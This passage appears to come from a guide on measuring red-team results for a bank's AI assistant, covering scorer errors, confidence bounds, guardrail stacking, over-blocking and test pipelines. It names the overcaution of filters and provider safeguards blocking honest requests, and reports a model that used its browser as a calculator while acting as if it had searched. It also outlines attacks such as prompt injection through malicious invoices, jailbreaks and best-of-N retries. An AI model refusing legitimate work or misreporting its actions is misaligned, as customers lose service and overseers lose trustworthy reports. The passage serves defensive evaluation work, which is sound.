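The match with the labels is exact because the error rates came from the same labels. In practice, testers would estimate the error rates from a labelled sample and apply the correction to thousands of unlabelled replies.

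With Llama Guard 3's error rates, the correction lowers the observed rate when the true rate is below about 24% and raises it when the true rate is above that. If the scorer flagged only 1% of replies from another system, the formula would give a negative number, because false alarms alone should have produced about 2%. This would suggest that the true rate is low and that the sample can't provide a precise estimate.

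*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. A scorer whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.55 is barely better than a coin flip. Its denominator is 0.10, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected rate.

The correction also assumes that the scorer makes the same errors on the new replies as on the labelled ones. In the data from Wan and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier caught 17 of 22 successes on Llama-2 but only 10 of 26 on Llama-3. If a team corrected the Llama-3 result using the error rates measured on Llama-2, the estimate would fall from 1.9% to 0.9%, further from the 5.0% given by the labels.

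### Errors that grow with the attack

Attacks can make scorers less accurate by producing strange text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four specialised scorers on replies from four open-weight models, using 6,642 human labels. When harmful and harmless replies were equally common, the scorers were often right only about half the time. The test was harder than ordinary use because it included only replies that another scorer had flagged, which removed most of the easy refusals. Still, the human labellers judged only 1,437 of the flagged replies harmful.

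Repeated attempts make false alarms a bigger problem. The bank gives each scenario ten tries. If a scorer wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in ten tries is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The chance is much higher for an attack that tries thousands of variations. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, such an attack had the highest reported success rate of those tested, but the lowest after correction for false alarms. The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. A person can also read the flagged replies before anyone counts the scenario as broken.

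Adding more judges doesn't reliably help, since the same study found kinds of request on which the scorers were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong.

Newer general-purpose judges seem to do better. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, compared garak's own scorers, 82% of which follow fixed rules, with a judge based on Grok-4.1. The two disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of 25 attack categories. Across those 22, the judge was 89% accurate and garak's scorers 72%. These figures are less certain than they look, because accuracy was measured against another language model, which agreed with a person on 93% of 200 replies. garak's scorers were better in four categories. A majority vote of three judges did slightly worse than the best judge alone. Using the judge for every category added $5.25 to a scan that cost about $15, so accuracy is a better reason than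 cost for keeping some of the fixed rules.

### False successes at the Commonwealth Bank

Some false successes come from system faults rather than from how a scorer reads a response. Liu and colleagues, whose training loop attacks a guardrail at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, checked apparent successes by hand in early tests and found that the raw count could overstate real breaks. They warn that such a count can include guardrail outages, checks that failed open, judges' mistakes and correct refusals scored as breaks, but they don't report how often each occurred.

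If a harmful reply gets through because the output filter timed out, our bank should report a system fault but leave the reply out of the success rate for attacks on the filter.

Judges can also count an attack as successful when it achieved something other than its intended goal. Liu and colleagues picked out 274 attacks that the judge, Opus 4.8, had counted as wins even though its explanations seemed to describe some other failure. One author reviewed them all and found that none had achieved the intended goal. This shows that a capable judge can make the error repeatedly, but not how common the error is, because the team deliberately selected suspicious cases and had only one reviewer.

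Suppose an attack on our bank's assistant is meant to elicit investment advice, but the reply reveals another customer's balance instead. The testers should record this as a serious leak. If they record it as investment advice, the engineers will work on the wrong filter, and an attacker trained on the results will learn to cause leaks rather than elicit investment advice.

A smaller model called Jev rejected 223 of the 274 false wins. But on a larger set of recorded attacks, it accepted only about two-thirds of those that Opus had judged to be breaks. Some of its success on the false wins may therefore reflect a general tendency to judge that attacks failed. How much is unknown because the larger set has no human labels.

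An attack can also be invalid. A test of a filter that detects personal data has to contain such data. If the attacking model leaves out the customer's phone number, a filter that finds nothing has worked correctly. The Commonwealth Bank's loop therefore gives an attack no credit unless it contains the prescribed value.

Liu and colleagues also have a rule for failed measurements. If the target returns an empty reply or the program can't interpret the scorer's output, the attempt gets a compliance score of 1, the same as a perfect defence, so the attacker can't get a reward from an outage. The program then excludes the attempt from training and tracks it separately.

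A reply that the judge could not grade isn't evidence that the defence worked. Suppose 1,000 attempts produce 45 successes, 855 failures and 100 ungraded replies. Counting the ungraded replies as failures gives a success rate of 4.5%, and leaving them out gives 5.0%. If all 100 were successes, the true rate is 14.5%. That is an extreme case, but judges sometimes refuse to grade harmful material, so the ungraded replies may be more harmful than average. Wu and colleagues chose their judge models mainly for low refusal rates.

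Inspect, the testing tool, leaves ungraded replies out of the rate and counts them separately. But UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* explains that the tool normally averages repeated runs of a scenario before it counts ungraded replies. A scenario with one graded run and nine ungraded ones would therefore appear fully scored, so the bank should count ungraded replies run by run.

### Validating a scorer

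Judges first need a written criterion for success. The bank already has one for fraud, along with a severity scale, but should add rules for methods that would not work, obvious jokes and harm unrelated to the attack's goal. Wan and colleagues varied their rule with the seriousness of the request. For weapons or hacking, a reply that offered steps counted as a success even if the steps would fail, while fake news counted only if it could cause harm.

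Next, people label a sample of replies without seeing the scorer's verdicts. For the bank, the annotators should include fraud specialists, because people can't reliably judge claims about subjects they don't know. A second person should label some of the same replies to show how much the labels depend on who made them.

The sample has to include replies that the scorer didn't flag, or the team won't find the breaks the scorer missed. Suppose the scorer flags 1,000 of the bank's 20,000 attempts. The team labels a random 200 of the flagged replies and finds 150 real breaks, then labels a random 400 of the other 19,000 and finds four. Scaled up, that is 750 real breaks among the flagged replies and 190 among the rest. The true success rate is about 940/20,000, or 4.7%, and the scorer's sensitivity is about 750/940, or 80%. The estimate of 190 is based on only four cases, so the plausible range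 is about 50 to 490. The bank may want to label more of the unflagged replies to narrow it.

Whether false positives or missed successes matter more depends on how the scorer is used. Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* reports error rates for scorers in PyRIT. One GPT-4o scorer, which counts anything other than a refusal as a success, caught 96% of real successes, but 24% of the successes it reported were false positives. Another, which checks whether the reply met the attacker's objective, caught only 70% of real successes, but 11% of those it reported were false positives. The refusal scorer is better for collecting replies for people to review. It is riskier in an automated conversation because PyRIT ends the attack at the first reported success, so a false positive could stop an attack that would have worked later in the conversation.

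Teams still need to measure error rates locally, even when published rates exist. The eight labelled files used in one of Microsoft's examples cover subjects such as privacy and violence, but not fraud. According to garak's *Detector Quality Metrics*, some of the tool's scorers have no measured error rates, and language models supplied some of the labels used to test the others.

The team should then record the scorer's exact model version, prompt, settings and cutoff. PyRIT computes an identifier from the scorer's configuration, so a changed prompt or temperature counts as a new scorer and needs its own error rates. The cutoff also affects the measured success rate. Wan and colleagues got a rate of 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 or more on a five-point scale as successes, and 1.3% from the same judgements when they counted only 5s.

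A new judge model needs its own check, even if it is only a minor update of the old one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of three open-weight judges on research proposals. One became more lenient, and another may have become slightly stricter. The third, Mistral-Small 3.2, gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal and produced no formatting errors, so a monitor that checked only for failed gradings would have missed the problem.

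Zhang and Yang suggest running about 200 test gradings before switching to a new judge. If all the scores have moved up or down together, the team can adjust the cutoff. If the ranking has changed, the team has to rescore the old replies with the new judge. If nearly everything gets the same score, the team shouldn't use the new judge for that task. The test should use the bank's own labelled attacks, because the Mistral judge that failed on research proposals could still tell good from bad when it reviewed code.

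## What the results can and cannot establish

Even perfect scoring would establish only what happened during the test. To decide whether to release its assistant, the bank has to infer from those results how the assistant will handle new attacks and new customers.

One confirmed break proves that a weakness exists. If a line in an invoice gets the assistant to pay a thief, the weakness is real however many other attacks fail. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this use of red teaming an "existence proof", and it needs no statistics. A test that finds no breaks shows only that the attacks the team tried rarely work, and the number of attempts determines how low a success rate the team can claim.

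### What a clean result rules out

Say each attempt succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 300 failures in a row, the upper bound on the true rate is about 1%, because a true rate of 1% would produce such a run only about 5% of the time. "Up to 1% at 95% confidence" means only this. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 1%, since that probability also depends on what the bank had reason to believe before the test.

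Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how often a flawed system would pass such a test. The first column below is for a test the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

| True success rate | Clean result in 520 tries | In 2,100 tries | In 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% |
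| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

A test of 520 tries would very likely reveal a failure that happens once in 100 attempts, but would probably miss one that happens once in 10,000. Sampling alone is impractical for the rarest failures. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), a paper on certifying ordinary software, shows that confirming a failure rate below one in a billion takes about three billion runs without a failure. It proposes proving most of the program correct and sampling only the rest. If the unproved part covers a thousandth of the inputs, three million runs are enough. Nobody can prove much about a language model, but the bank can take a similar approach to payments. If the payment system itself enforces the daily limit, testers don't have to estimate how often an attacker could persuade the assistant to exceed it.

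A clean result can be good evidence about how common a failure is. Kaur compares the hypothesis that a system fails on 1% of prompts with the hypothesis that it fails on 0.5%. A clean run of 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate. A run with one break is still about 7 times as likely at the lower rate, because at 1% the testers would expect about five breaks. A single break therefore proves that the weakness exists and suggests that it is uncommon. When the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, either result changes the odds by less than a factor of two.

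These calculations do not measure the testers' skill. To check it, Kaur recommends a positive control, which is the same test run on a system known to be weak. Suppose a campaign would break 90% of weak systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a system, that is 9-to-1 evidence that the system is acceptable. If the campaign would break 85% of acceptable systems, the same result is only 1.5-to-1 evidence. The bank could use an old release with a known fault as its control. A copy with the filters switched off would be a poor control because almost anyone could break it.

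### Repeated tries

An attacker who fails can usually try again. At 1% per try, the chance that at least one of 100 tries works is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63, or 63%.

After 300 tries it is 95%. An attack success rate of 1% sounds low, but a patient attacker could get through in an evening.

The formula requires the success rate for one goal, and using an average over many goals can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose the bank tests 100 scenarios and 1% of all attempts succeed. If every scenario has a 1% chance of being broken per try, 100 tries at each will break about 63 of them. If attempts always succeed in one scenario and never in the other 99, 100 tries at each will break one.

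Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested how well 100 tries per request predict the results of 1,000. They used 159 harmful requests, three attack methods, two models and two scorers. The obvious approach is to take each request's observed success rate and apply the formula above. This treats a request that failed 100 times as unbreakable, so it underestimates the risk, and its predictions were off by 12.04 percentage points on average. Feng and colleagues instead assumed that the chances of success vary between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. That cut the average error to 1.66 points. Their best version predicts the share of requests broken after N tries from the share broken after n:

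broken after N = 1 − (1 − broken after n) × (n/N)^α,

where α comes from fitting the curve to the test results. If 80% of requests broke within 100 tries and α is 0.4, the prediction for 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.2 × 0.1^0.4, or about 92%.

The number of tries can also change which attack appears more dangerous. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method succeeded less often than another on a single try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A bank that ranked its weaknesses by single-try results might not fix the most serious one first.

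The prediction assumes that every try at a request has the same chance of success, so it doesn't account for an attacker who learns from refusals or a bank that suspends an account after forty blocked messages. The method also counts the scorer's false alarms as breaks, and these add up over 1,000 tries. It is a good way to save computing time on a repetitive attack, but it can't replace a skilled attacker.

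### Related attacks count for less

The 1% bound depends on having 300 separate pieces of evidence. If the bank's 300 failed attempts were all rewordings of the novelist's request, the team has far fewer than 300.

The standard correction, which Kaur applies to red teaming, shrinks the count:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of related attempts in each group and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly their results go together. The bank's scope allows 20,000 automated attempts at ten tries per scenario. If all 20,000 were independent and none succeeded, the bound would be 0.015%. With ρ at 0.5, the effective number is about 3,600 and the bound rises to about 0.08%. Kaur warns that putting the effective number into the simple formula is only an approximation. There is a practical difficulty too. If every attempt failed, the results contain no variation from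 which to estimate ρ, so the team has to take a value from earlier tests or assume a high one.

The scenarios may also resemble one another, as the attacks in Tava's training runs came to do.

The correction is larger for human testers. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial by Kaur's count. A second trial requires a different person who starts afresh without seeing the first tester's notes. If the bank's four testers work separately for ten days and none finds a universal jailbreak, that counts as four trials, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 53% on the share of similar testers who would find one. Human testing is still worth the money for the faults it finds, but it can't establish that the failure rate is low.

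Reports often leave unclear whether they are counting prompts or replies. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported harmful replies to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, so a reader can work out the share of prompts that produced a harmful reply but not the share of replies that were harmful. Users would care about the second figure because they receive replies.

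### When two success rates can be compared

The bank will want to know whether release 42 is better than release 41, or whether one vendor's filter is better than another's. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of this kind are unsound, even with large samples.

One paper treats an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. To define that probability, a team has to state what counts as success, which harmful goals it is sampling from, and what the attacker may do. Comparing two success rates is meaningful if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing, which the paper calls conceptual coherence, and each rate measures its own probability accurately, which it calls measurement validity. Similarly, doctors would reject a study that compared three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another, however many patients it had.

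Red teamers have sometimes compared the success rates of attacks that got different numbers of tries. Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that their attack succeeded on 89% of requests, against 31% for an older one, GCG. But their method generated 392 replies to each request and kept the most promising one, while GCG got only one reply. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 replies. The new attack may be better, but these two success rates aren't enough to establish that.

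Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how well repetition alone would work. Chu and colleagues had given 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries each, but their baseline gave each unaltered request only one. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave each unaltered request 50 tries on one of the same models, at a higher randomness setting, 83% succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88%. The scorers weren't identical, so the five-point gap means little, but most of the other methods had scored below 60% on that model. Vendors of sophisticated attack tools should have to show that their tools work better than repeating the unaltered request.

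Some of that 83% is probably due to the requests, many of which weren't harmful. Chu and colleagues had written them to break AI companies' usage policies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten requests about political activities, one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. The original study had reported success rates above 80% in that category as a failure of OpenAI's safeguards, but answering a permitted request isn't a failure.

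Scorer error can also create a difference between two equally safe systems. In one of the paper's examples, attacks on both systems succeed 50% of the time and the scorer is right about 80% of replies from each, yet it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other. This happens if it catches 76% of real breaks on the first system and wrongly flags 16% of failures, while on the second it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%:

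0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.46,

0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.60.

The numbers in this example are invented, but this kind of scoring error has occurred in practice. Another team found that its scorers often mistook a harmless habit of Claude 2.1, rare in other models, for a break. The bank should therefore measure its scorer's errors separately on each system it compares. Otherwise, if Release 42 refuses in a new style that the scorer misreads, the bank would mistake a change in wording for a change in safety.

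The paper's argument applies to comparisons. It doesn't weaken a finding that a particular invoice diverted a particular payment.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Running the same attacks against both releases removes most of these problems. But a low score on a fixed set may only mean that the guardrail detects those particular attacks. Published defences have often done well on fixed sets and then failed against adaptive attackers. This fits the evidence reviewed by Srivastava and colleagues that newly generated tests expose more unsafe behaviour than static ones.

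A claim that a guardrail resists attack needs, at minimum, evidence from a serious adaptive test. The attackers should know roughly how the guardrail works, change their approach when it stops them, and have enough time to try several ideas. Rerunning an attack designed for a different product doesn't qualify, even if a program generates thousands of versions of it.

A fixed set can provide some evidence on this point if the engineers haven't seen all of it. Kaur suggests reporting success rates for familiar attacks next to those for attack families the team held back. Suppose the bank tunes its filter on malicious invoices and holds back malicious emails. If 1% of the invoices and 20% of the emails then succeed, the filter has mostly learned to block malicious invoices rather than attacks in general.

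An adaptive attack that finds nothing doesn't prove safety either. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search for failures can look in the wrong place or stop too early. It can also find failures so rare that no user would ever meet them. But even a string of characters that no honest customer would type is a danger to the bank if a thief can copy it from a website.

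### Why the miss rates of stacked guardrails don't multiply

Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1% if they failed independently. The combined miss rate is usually higher, because an attack that gets past one filter is more likely than average to be hard to detect.

In this invented example, nine in ten attacks are plain and the rest are well disguised. Within each type, the two filters make mistakes independently of each other.

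| Type of attack | Share of attacks | Missed by each filter | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90% | 2% | 0.04% |
| Disguised | 10% | 82% | 67% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 6.8% |

Together, the two guardrails miss nearly seven times as many attacks as you would expect from multiplying their separate miss rates. If an attacker notices which type of attack works and sends only that type, the miss rate rises to 67%. Even a correctly measured miss rate for the whole stack therefore applies only to the mixture of attacks in the test, because an adaptive attacker changes that mixture.

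Two filters that each have a 10% miss rate could also do better than 1% together. Their combined miss rate can be anywhere from 0%, if they never miss the same input, to 10%, if they always do. This is a reason to buy a second filter that works differently from the first, and to judge it by how many of the first filter's misses it catches. A second filter with an excellent overall score may add very little if it was trained on the same data as the first.

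### A million requests a day

Say the assistant receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks, and the filter catches 95 of those.

| Over-blocking rate | Honest requests blocked per day | Attacks blocked per day | Share of blocks that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 10,000 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 95 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 95 | 49% |

A filter that wrongly blocks one honest request in a thousand is good by most standards, but more than nine in ten of the messages it blocks come from honest customers. If the bank suspended accounts after a single block, most of those accounts would belong to honest customers.

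A test with equal numbers of attacks and honest requests hides how much the share of correct blocks depends on the mix of requests. With 5,000 of each, a filter that blocks 95% of attacks and about 0.1% of honest requests would block 4,750 attacks and about five honest requests, so 99.9% of its blocks would be correct. That share would fall if attacks were rarer, even if the filter stayed the same.

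A customer's risk of being wrongly blocked also builds up over time. At a rate of 0.1% per message, someone who sends 1,000 messages over a few years has a 63% chance of at least one wrongful block if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a customer who writes in an unusual dialect may be blocked every week while most people never are.

If the filter passes all 5,000 of the bank's legitimate test requests, then by the rule of three the true over-blocking rate could still be as high as 0.06%, which would block 600 legitimate requests a day. The bank's sample contains far more questions about fraud than ordinary traffic, so the measured rate is probably higher than the rate customers would experience.

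### From the test to live traffic

The simplest way to forecast failures is to multiply the number of requests by the failure rate per request. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this method and shows that the estimate depends on the definition of "failure". A broad definition that counts gibberish, for example, can change how two models compare.

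The bank also has to apply the test's success rate to the number of attack attempts it expects. If 0.5% of attempts succeed in a test and the bank expects 100 attempts a day, it should expect about one success every two days, or roughly 180 a year. Applying the same rate to all million daily requests would wrongly predict 5,000 successes a day. Even the estimate of 180 is uncertain, because thieves who find an attack that works will repeat it and tell others, so the live success rate could climb quickly after the first break.

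Jones and colleagues at Anthropic forecast failures too rare to appear in a test. A query that the model refuses today might get a forbidden answer once in 10,000 tries. They estimate that probability for every test query, look at how the highest values grow as the number of queries increases, and extend the trend. With 1,000 queries, for instance, the increase in probability from the worst 1% to the worst 0.1% helps predict the worst 0.001%. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of dangerous chemical and biological answers across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

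An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten is useful for deciding whether a problem will show up once a year or every day. But the method assumes that test and live queries come from the same source and that attackers don't adapt. The largest extrapolation in the paper was by a factor of 1,000. The method also relies on only the ten highest values in each test, so an unlucky sample can make the estimate inaccurate.

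In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) checked OpenAI's forecasts against real traffic after release. They took real conversations with an older model, removed the last reply and had the new model write it instead. They counted 20 kinds of bad behaviour in these replies to predict how often each would occur after release. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst underestimated by a factor of 21 how often a model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something.

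The comparison with adversarial tests is the most relevant part for red teamers. OpenAI also keeps sets of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. For behaviours whose real rate changed by at least half, those prompts predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, close to chance, while the simulated conversations predicted it 92% of the time. This is fairly direct evidence that a test set built from past failures is a poor predictor of how often users will meet such failures.

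For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same, because many of them did. It replays what past users typed, so it can't predict new kinds of attack. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations also has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. A bank could use the same method to forecast over-blocking by running last month's conversations through the new filter. Forecasting theft this way would be much harder, because the thieves in those conversations were trying to beat the old filter.

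Forecasting a guardrail's live failure rate from a test requires some reason to think that the test resembles real use. Kaur shows that without one, a test that finds no failures puts no limit on the live failure rate, because all the failures could be in traffic the test left out. Kaur measured the wording of two popular attack benchmarks and found that their prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled real users' messages. The prompts may still be good imitations of real attacks, which may also look unlike ordinary messages, but nobody has published a large collection of real attacks to check against.

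### The charge of security theater

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) say that presenting red teaming "as a panacea for every possible risk" verges on security theater, a term for measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. They are often cited as applying the term to AI red teaming in general, but they accept that companies may use red teaming effectively behind closed doors.

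The evidence includes six public exercises, on Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and several models at the DEF CON hacker conference. All six found problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Only three published examples of the harmful behaviour, and it was often impossible to tell whether the developers had fixed the problems. Crowdworkers with less than an hour per task tended to stick to the harms that were easiest to produce, so harder areas may have gone untested.

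*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that the field focuses too narrowly on technical flaws in models, even though red teaming began as a way to question a whole plan. It calls the practice "only a small part of a more complete set of tools".

In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) of Microsoft's red team acknowledge that nobody can guarantee the safety of an AI system and that the work of securing one will never be complete. They aim to raise the cost of an attack, ideally well above what the attacker stands to gain. A company does this by repeatedly breaking and fixing the system and by putting several defences around the model. The team also looks for harms that no benchmark covers yet, such as telephone scams that a language model connected to speech software could run by itself.

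The cost argument applies better to a bank than to most organisations, because a bank can put a figure on the attacker's gain. Few thieves will bother with an attack that takes 30 hours of skilled work and yields at most £250, unless the same attack then works on 10,000 accounts. The bank should therefore ask how far an attack can be reused as well as how long it took to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe cases chosen by the team that did the work, and provide no measurement showing that the work raised attackers' costs.

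Critics and practitioners agree that red teaming finds faults. Feffer and colleagues say that in all six of their cases, it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The later release of all six models is fairly weak evidence that the red teaming was theater, since a developer can fix a fault before release. The releases would be strong evidence if no result could have stopped them, but public accounts rarely give enough detail to tell. The charge of theater is therefore fair against a company whose whole answer is "we red teamed it", but much weaker against one that said beforehand what result would delay the launch and can show what it changed afterwards.

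### What a result supports

The bank might make the claims below about its assistant. Each verdict assumes that the scorer is reliable and that the tested system matches the live one.

| Claim | Evidence offered | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "A malicious invoice can redirect a payment." | One confirmed break | Supported |
| "At most about 1% of attempts like these succeed." | No breaks in 300 independent attempts | Supported, at 95% confidence, for that kind of attack |
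| "Release 42 resists these attacks better than release 41." | Same attacks, tries and success criterion, with scorer errors checked on both; a gap too large for chance | Supported for these attacks |
| "The filter resists new attacks." | A low success rate on a fixed set | Weak; stronger if the engineers had never seen that family of attack |
| "A skilled attacker would need weeks." | Four testers found nothing in ten days | Weak; four trials at most |
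| "We expect about 180 successful attacks a year." | Test success rate times expected attempts | Weak; attackers adapt and repeat what works |
| "Together, our two filters miss 1% of attacks." | Each misses 10% when tested alone | Not supported; anything from 0% to 10% is possible |
| "Our assistant is safer than a competitor's." | Success rates from two different tests | Not supported |
| "Nearly everyone we block is an attacker." | 99.9% of blocks were correct in a test with equal numbers of attacks and honest requests | Not supported; attacks are far rarer in live traffic |
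| "Nobody can jailbreak the assistant." | Any number of failed attacks | Not supported |

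## Where automated tests run in the release pipeline

The bank's test results are no longer valid once anyone changes the assistant. If staff make ten changes in a working day, the four testers can't repeat their tests after each one. The pipeline therefore has to run tests automatically, and the bank must decide which changes trigger which tests and how long programmers should wait for the results.

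### Changes that can weaken a guardrail

A guardrail can get weaker while its own code stays the same.

| Change | What can go wrong | Tests it should trigger |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The model refuses different things or calls tools in new ways | Short check, then a full nightly scan before release |
| Edited system prompt | An instruction that stopped an old attack disappears | Short check, with extra requests for forbidden advice and extra honest questions |
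| New filter threshold | Missed attacks or over-blocking increase | The filter alone on attacks and honest requests, then the short check |
| New tool | A prompt injection has a new action to trigger | Threat modelling, injections aimed at the tool, and human testing if it can move money |
| New documents | A document contains hidden instructions or private data | Injection and leak tests that retrieve those documents |
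| Provider's silent update | The model or an outside filter changes and nobody at the bank knows | A fixed set of tests, run on a schedule |

A threshold change takes the least work to test because it doesn't alter the filter's scores. If the bank has saved the scores for its test messages, it can calculate the new miss rate and over-blocking rate in seconds. It then runs the whole assistant only on the messages that the filter newly lets through, to see how the model responds.

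Tests for a new model need ordinary tasks as well as attacks, because the model may come with provider safeguards that block legitimate work. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI warned before releasing Astra that its safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse. A task running through the API would then stop. A bank whose software uses the API could upgrade and see honest payments stop halfway, even though its own filters hadn't changed.

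The events that trigger the tests need checking too. Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration for LLM Evaluation and Security* gives an example that runs tests when someone edits the prompts folder or the test configuration. A bank that copied it unchanged would run no tests after a change to a threshold or a tool. The bank should keep every setting in files that the pipeline monitors, because changing a threshold in a vendor's web console creates no code change to trigger a test.

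### Threat modelling at the design stage

Some faults are easier to remove before anyone writes code. Suppose a product team wants the assistant to read customers' email to find their bills. The designers, a security engineer and someone from the fraud team could spend an hour or two on a threat model. They would note that anyone can write to the mailbox, that the assistant can propose a payment after reading a message, and that the customer's approval may be the only thing that stops a bad payment. They might decide that the assistant may never add a new payee because of an email. If the payment system enforces that rule, it removes a family of attacks that testers would otherwise have to try. The group then writes the first tests for the remaining risks, so that the tests are ready by the time the tool is built.

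### Four tiers of tests

Programmers who have to wait an hour for tests after each change will look for ways around them, but a five-minute test can't cover much. Teams therefore run small tests often and large ones rarely. Microsoft recommends red teaming when a team upgrades or fine-tunes a model, before deployment, and on a schedule afterwards. The bank can also run a short check on every code change.

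If each test takes about six seconds, 1,000 tests take about 100 minutes when run one at a time, or 5 minutes when run 20 at a time. The bank's schedule might look like this.

| Tier | Purpose | When | Size | Running time | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short check | Catch old faults that have returned and obvious new ones | Every code change | 1,000 tests | 5 minutes, 20 in parallel | 10 minutes |
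| Nightly scan | Cover more attack families, languages and input types | 1 a.m. | 20,000 tests | 100 minutes, 20 in parallel | 4 hours |
| Full campaign | Find new kinds of attack | Before each major release, and at least quarterly | 100,000 tests, plus four people for ten days | About 8 hours for the automated part | Two weeks |
| Live tests | Notice silent updates and differences between the test copy and the live system | Every six hours | 100 tests | 10 minutes, one at a time | 20 minutes |

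The short check could send 400 attacks and 100 honest requests, twice each. garak recommends at least two replies to each message. Most of the attacks should come from the regression suite, a stored set of past attacks that the bank reruns on every new version.

Adaptive attacks fit better in the nightly scan, because a conversation of 50 attempts takes at least five minutes even when others run in parallel. A stronger guardrail can also make the scan longer. Red Hat's *Test model safety with automated risk assessment* describes a process in which only messages that the model has refused so far go on to the next, more sophisticated attack. The scan therefore takes longest on a strong model, which faces every stage, so the bank should base its time limit on a run against a good release.

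A default garak scan sends 80,000 requests or more, which is more than the bank's nightly scan. According to garak's documentation, running them in sequence often takes days and sometimes weeks. At six seconds each, 80,000 requests would take five and a half days in sequence, or a little over four hours with 32 in parallel, the number the documentation recommends for remote systems. The parallel run would take somewhat longer in practice because garak finishes all the requests in one probe module before starting the next. The bank could save this scan for the full campaign.

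A release counts as major if it introduces a new model generation, a tool that can move money, or a new language. The automated part of the campaign should finish before the human testers start.

The live tests go through the ordinary app from accounts the bank owns, and any payments go to other accounts it owns. The test set stays fixed so that changes in the system show up in the results. If Tuesday's results differ sharply from Monday's and the bank released nothing in between, a supplier has probably changed something. Staff can exempt the test accounts from suspension, but the filters must treat messages from those accounts like anyone else's.

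### Token costs

Say that in each test the assistant and the scorer together read 3,000 tokens and write 500. A thousand tests then use 3 million input tokens and half a million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so 1,000 tests cost

3 × $8 + 0.5 × $40 = $44.

The same tests cost $5.50 with a small model from 2025, at the prices of $1 and $5 listed in Anthropic's *Claude 4.5 Haiku*. They cost $0.55 with GPT-6 Luna, at the prices of $0.10 and $0.50 listed in CostBench's *OpenAI API Usage Pricing*. CostBench checked those prices against OpenAI's page on 10 October 2026.

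With ten code changes on each of 22 working days, and 30 nights, the monthly bill would be as follows.

| Tier | Tests a month | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short checks | 220,000 | $121 | $1,210 | $9,680 |
| Nightly scans | 600,000 | $330 | $3,300 | $26,400 |
| Live tests | 12,000 | $7 | $66 | $528 |
| Total | 832,000 | $458 | $4,576 | $36,608 |

A campaign of 100,000 tests adds $55, $550 or $4,400, plus the testers' pay. The test copy has to use the same model as the live assistant, so the bank can't simply pick the cheapest column. It can freely choose only the scorer, and only after measuring that scorer's errors. Agent tasks cost more than these figures because the model processes the whole conversation again at every step. A ten-step payment task could easily cost ten times as much as a single reply.

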